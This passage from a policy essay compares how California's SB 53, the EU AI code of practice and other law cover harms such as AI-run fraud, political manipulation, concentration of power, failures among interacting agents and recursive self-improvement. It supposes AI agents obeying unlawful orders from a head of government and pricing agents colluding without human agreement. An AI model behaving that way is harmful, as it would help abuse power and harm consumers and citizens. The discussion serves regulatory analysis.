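Both sides are still arguing over the details in Colorado. In October the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the Attorney General's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer and children's organisations in asking for stronger rules.

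The EU's rules for high-risk systems go further than Colorado's, but those for hiring and education won't apply until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Raposo thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay changed little and only gave Brussels more time. Until the rules apply, people in the EU have to rely on older equality and data protection law.

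**Fraud and manipulation.** SB 53 covers theft by false pretence, but not when a gang directs the AI agents that commit it. The gang is still guilty of fraud, but no criminal statute requires a developer to test how well its model can run a scam. The EU code comes closer to covering such fraud, because its entry on harmful manipulation includes deceiving large populations.

Political manipulation is less well covered in the United States. Election law restricts some conduct, such as certain payments and false statements about how to vote, but leaves much misleading persuasion unrestricted. One of the main disagreements about these lists is whether that is a gap or a deliberate protection of free speech.

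The federal FRONTIER Act would leave most of this state legislation standing.

### Harms with little law of their own

**Concentration of power.** Suppose a head of government replaces thousands of officials with AI agents that follow every instruction, including unlawful ones the officials would have refused. The agents remain under control and nobody is injured at first, so nothing on SB 53's list has happened.

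The EU code names concentration of power among the risks that signatories must consider. A company would find it harder to dismiss this risk as unrelated to advanced capabilities, because only a very capable model could do the work of many skilled people. But the company might have to assess itself, since AI developers are among the organisations that could gain such power. Constitutional and competition law forbid particular abuses, and are usually enforced after someone has committed them. They don't require a developer to find out whether its model would make an abuse easier.

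**Failures among interacting agents.** Two models that each pass every test can still cause harm when they interact. Fernández Ashman and colleagues cite German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without the owners agreeing to it. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems responded to each other's sales, and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared within minutes. In simulations of shared fisheries and pastures, language models used up the resource faster, until the system collapsed.

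SB 53 refers to an incident involving "a frontier model", in the singular, and its listed kinds of conduct don't include a price rise or a market crash. The EU code is broader because its sources of systemic risk include models that collude or conflict with other AI systems. Competition authorities and financial regulators can deal with some of the consequences, but an illegal agreement is hard to prove when the firms never communicated.

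The real cases show that automated systems can cause large harms by interacting, but the trading systems of 2010 were very different from today's frontier models. These cases are better evidence for market rules than for adding an entry to SB 53's list of catastrophic harms. The simulations used language models but did not involve a real fishery. OpenAI's July test is more relevant because about 1,200 agents used the same message board, though SB 53 failed to apply there for reasons other than the gap in its list.

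**AI that speeds up its own development.** Companies increasingly use their models to do the research that leads to better models. If AI took over all of this work, each generation could produce the next one faster, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. This would leave less time to find dangers and prepare for them. No legislature has listed it as a harm, perhaps because it isn't one in itself.

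SB 53 covers AI models doing AI research only indirectly, through the summaries that large developers normally send the state every three months on the risks of using their models internally. A developer doesn't have to disclose how much of its research its models do or how fast the models are improving. If research ran four times as fast, three months would bring as much progress as a year does now, so a summary could describe a model several generations old by the time the state received it.

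Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* that no law specifically limits what laboratories do with systems produced by recursive self-improvement. He still opposes new standards for now because he doubts that policymakers could design good ones. Ball now works at OpenAI, which has an interest in the question, but his doubt is reasonable. There is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI research, and a badly chosen limit could stop harmless work.

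His description fits the United States better than Europe. The EU code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and its entry on loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models. Signatories therefore have to consider this risk, though the Act's exemption for research may limit what the AI Office can enforce. In their November report on SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will also need to respond to recursive self-improvement.

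### The case for a longer list

Supporters of a wider list argue that the size of a harm shouldn't depend on whether it happens all at once. Fernández Ashman and colleagues, two of whom work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued this about the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting incidents in high-risk systems. They wanted the guidelines to include "cumulative, systemic, and non-physical forms of harm".

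People now use agents in settings where many systems interact. The group argues that looking for a single culprit in these settings can mean nobody reports a problem, because each company sees only its own small part. The victims may be a whole population, as when a Russian network called Pravda spread pro-Kremlin stories that several AI models then repeated as fact. No single user suffered an obvious injury, but people who relied on the models had less reliable information for political decisions. The group therefore wants confidential reporting channels for whistleblowers, researchers and civil society organisations, who might see a pattern that no company can.

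They also point out that several insurers were seeking to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks. If insurers won't cover such losses, suing afterwards is a weaker remedy for victims, especially when the defendant is a small company.

The EU code partly meets these demands. Its examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. Samwald and colleagues also wrote the precautionary principle into the code's recitals, for risks that science can't yet fully assess. Under that principle, a lack of good measurements alone is not a reason to leave a risk out.

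### The case for a short list

Legislators broadly agree about the listed hazards but might not agree about a longer list. A bill that also covered hate speech, election content and economic power would divide them on each subject and might not pass, in which case it would protect nobody.

Deaths and property damage are also much easier to measure than damage to democracy. A developer can test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, and an auditor can repeat the test. There is no comparable test for concentration of power. A company required to assess it might produce a long document that no outsider could check, and writing it would take staff away from testing for weapons risks. In 2025 CSET cited a report that fewer than half of the companies reviewed had described substantive testing for large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. If companies neglect even these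 widely accepted hazards, adding others to the list could make their testing worse.

The most serious objection is about speech. The EU code's examples include risks from "hateful, radicalising, or false content". To assess the risk from false content, a company has to decide which statements are false, and the AI Office can disagree. Officials would then have some influence over what a model tells millions of people about politics, including about the officials' own government. In the United States, the First Amendment protects much false and hateful speech, so a similar requirement in California would probably face a court challenge.

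Supporters can reply that the code specifies manipulation as a risk, not any particular opinion. A developer could measure how many people change their minds after talking to a model, regardless of which party benefits, but that would also count people persuaded by good arguments. To separate manipulation from honest persuasion, a tester has to judge whether the model deceived anyone, which again raises the question of what is true. Tests for specific techniques avoid some of this problem. A tester can check whether a model pretends to be human or invents a personal story without deciding whether its political conclusion is right.

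These objections don't apply equally to every missing harm. If California removed the words about human oversight from the cyber entry, a developer could run almost the same hacking tests as before, because the model's skill doesn't depend on who supervises it. Requiring companies to tell the state how much research their models carry out wouldn't restrict anyone's speech. Discrimination would be harder to add, since a model that treats applicants fairly in one hiring product may not do so in another. The employer using the product can test it on the actual job, which is a good reason to leave most regulation of discrimination to laws like Colorado's.
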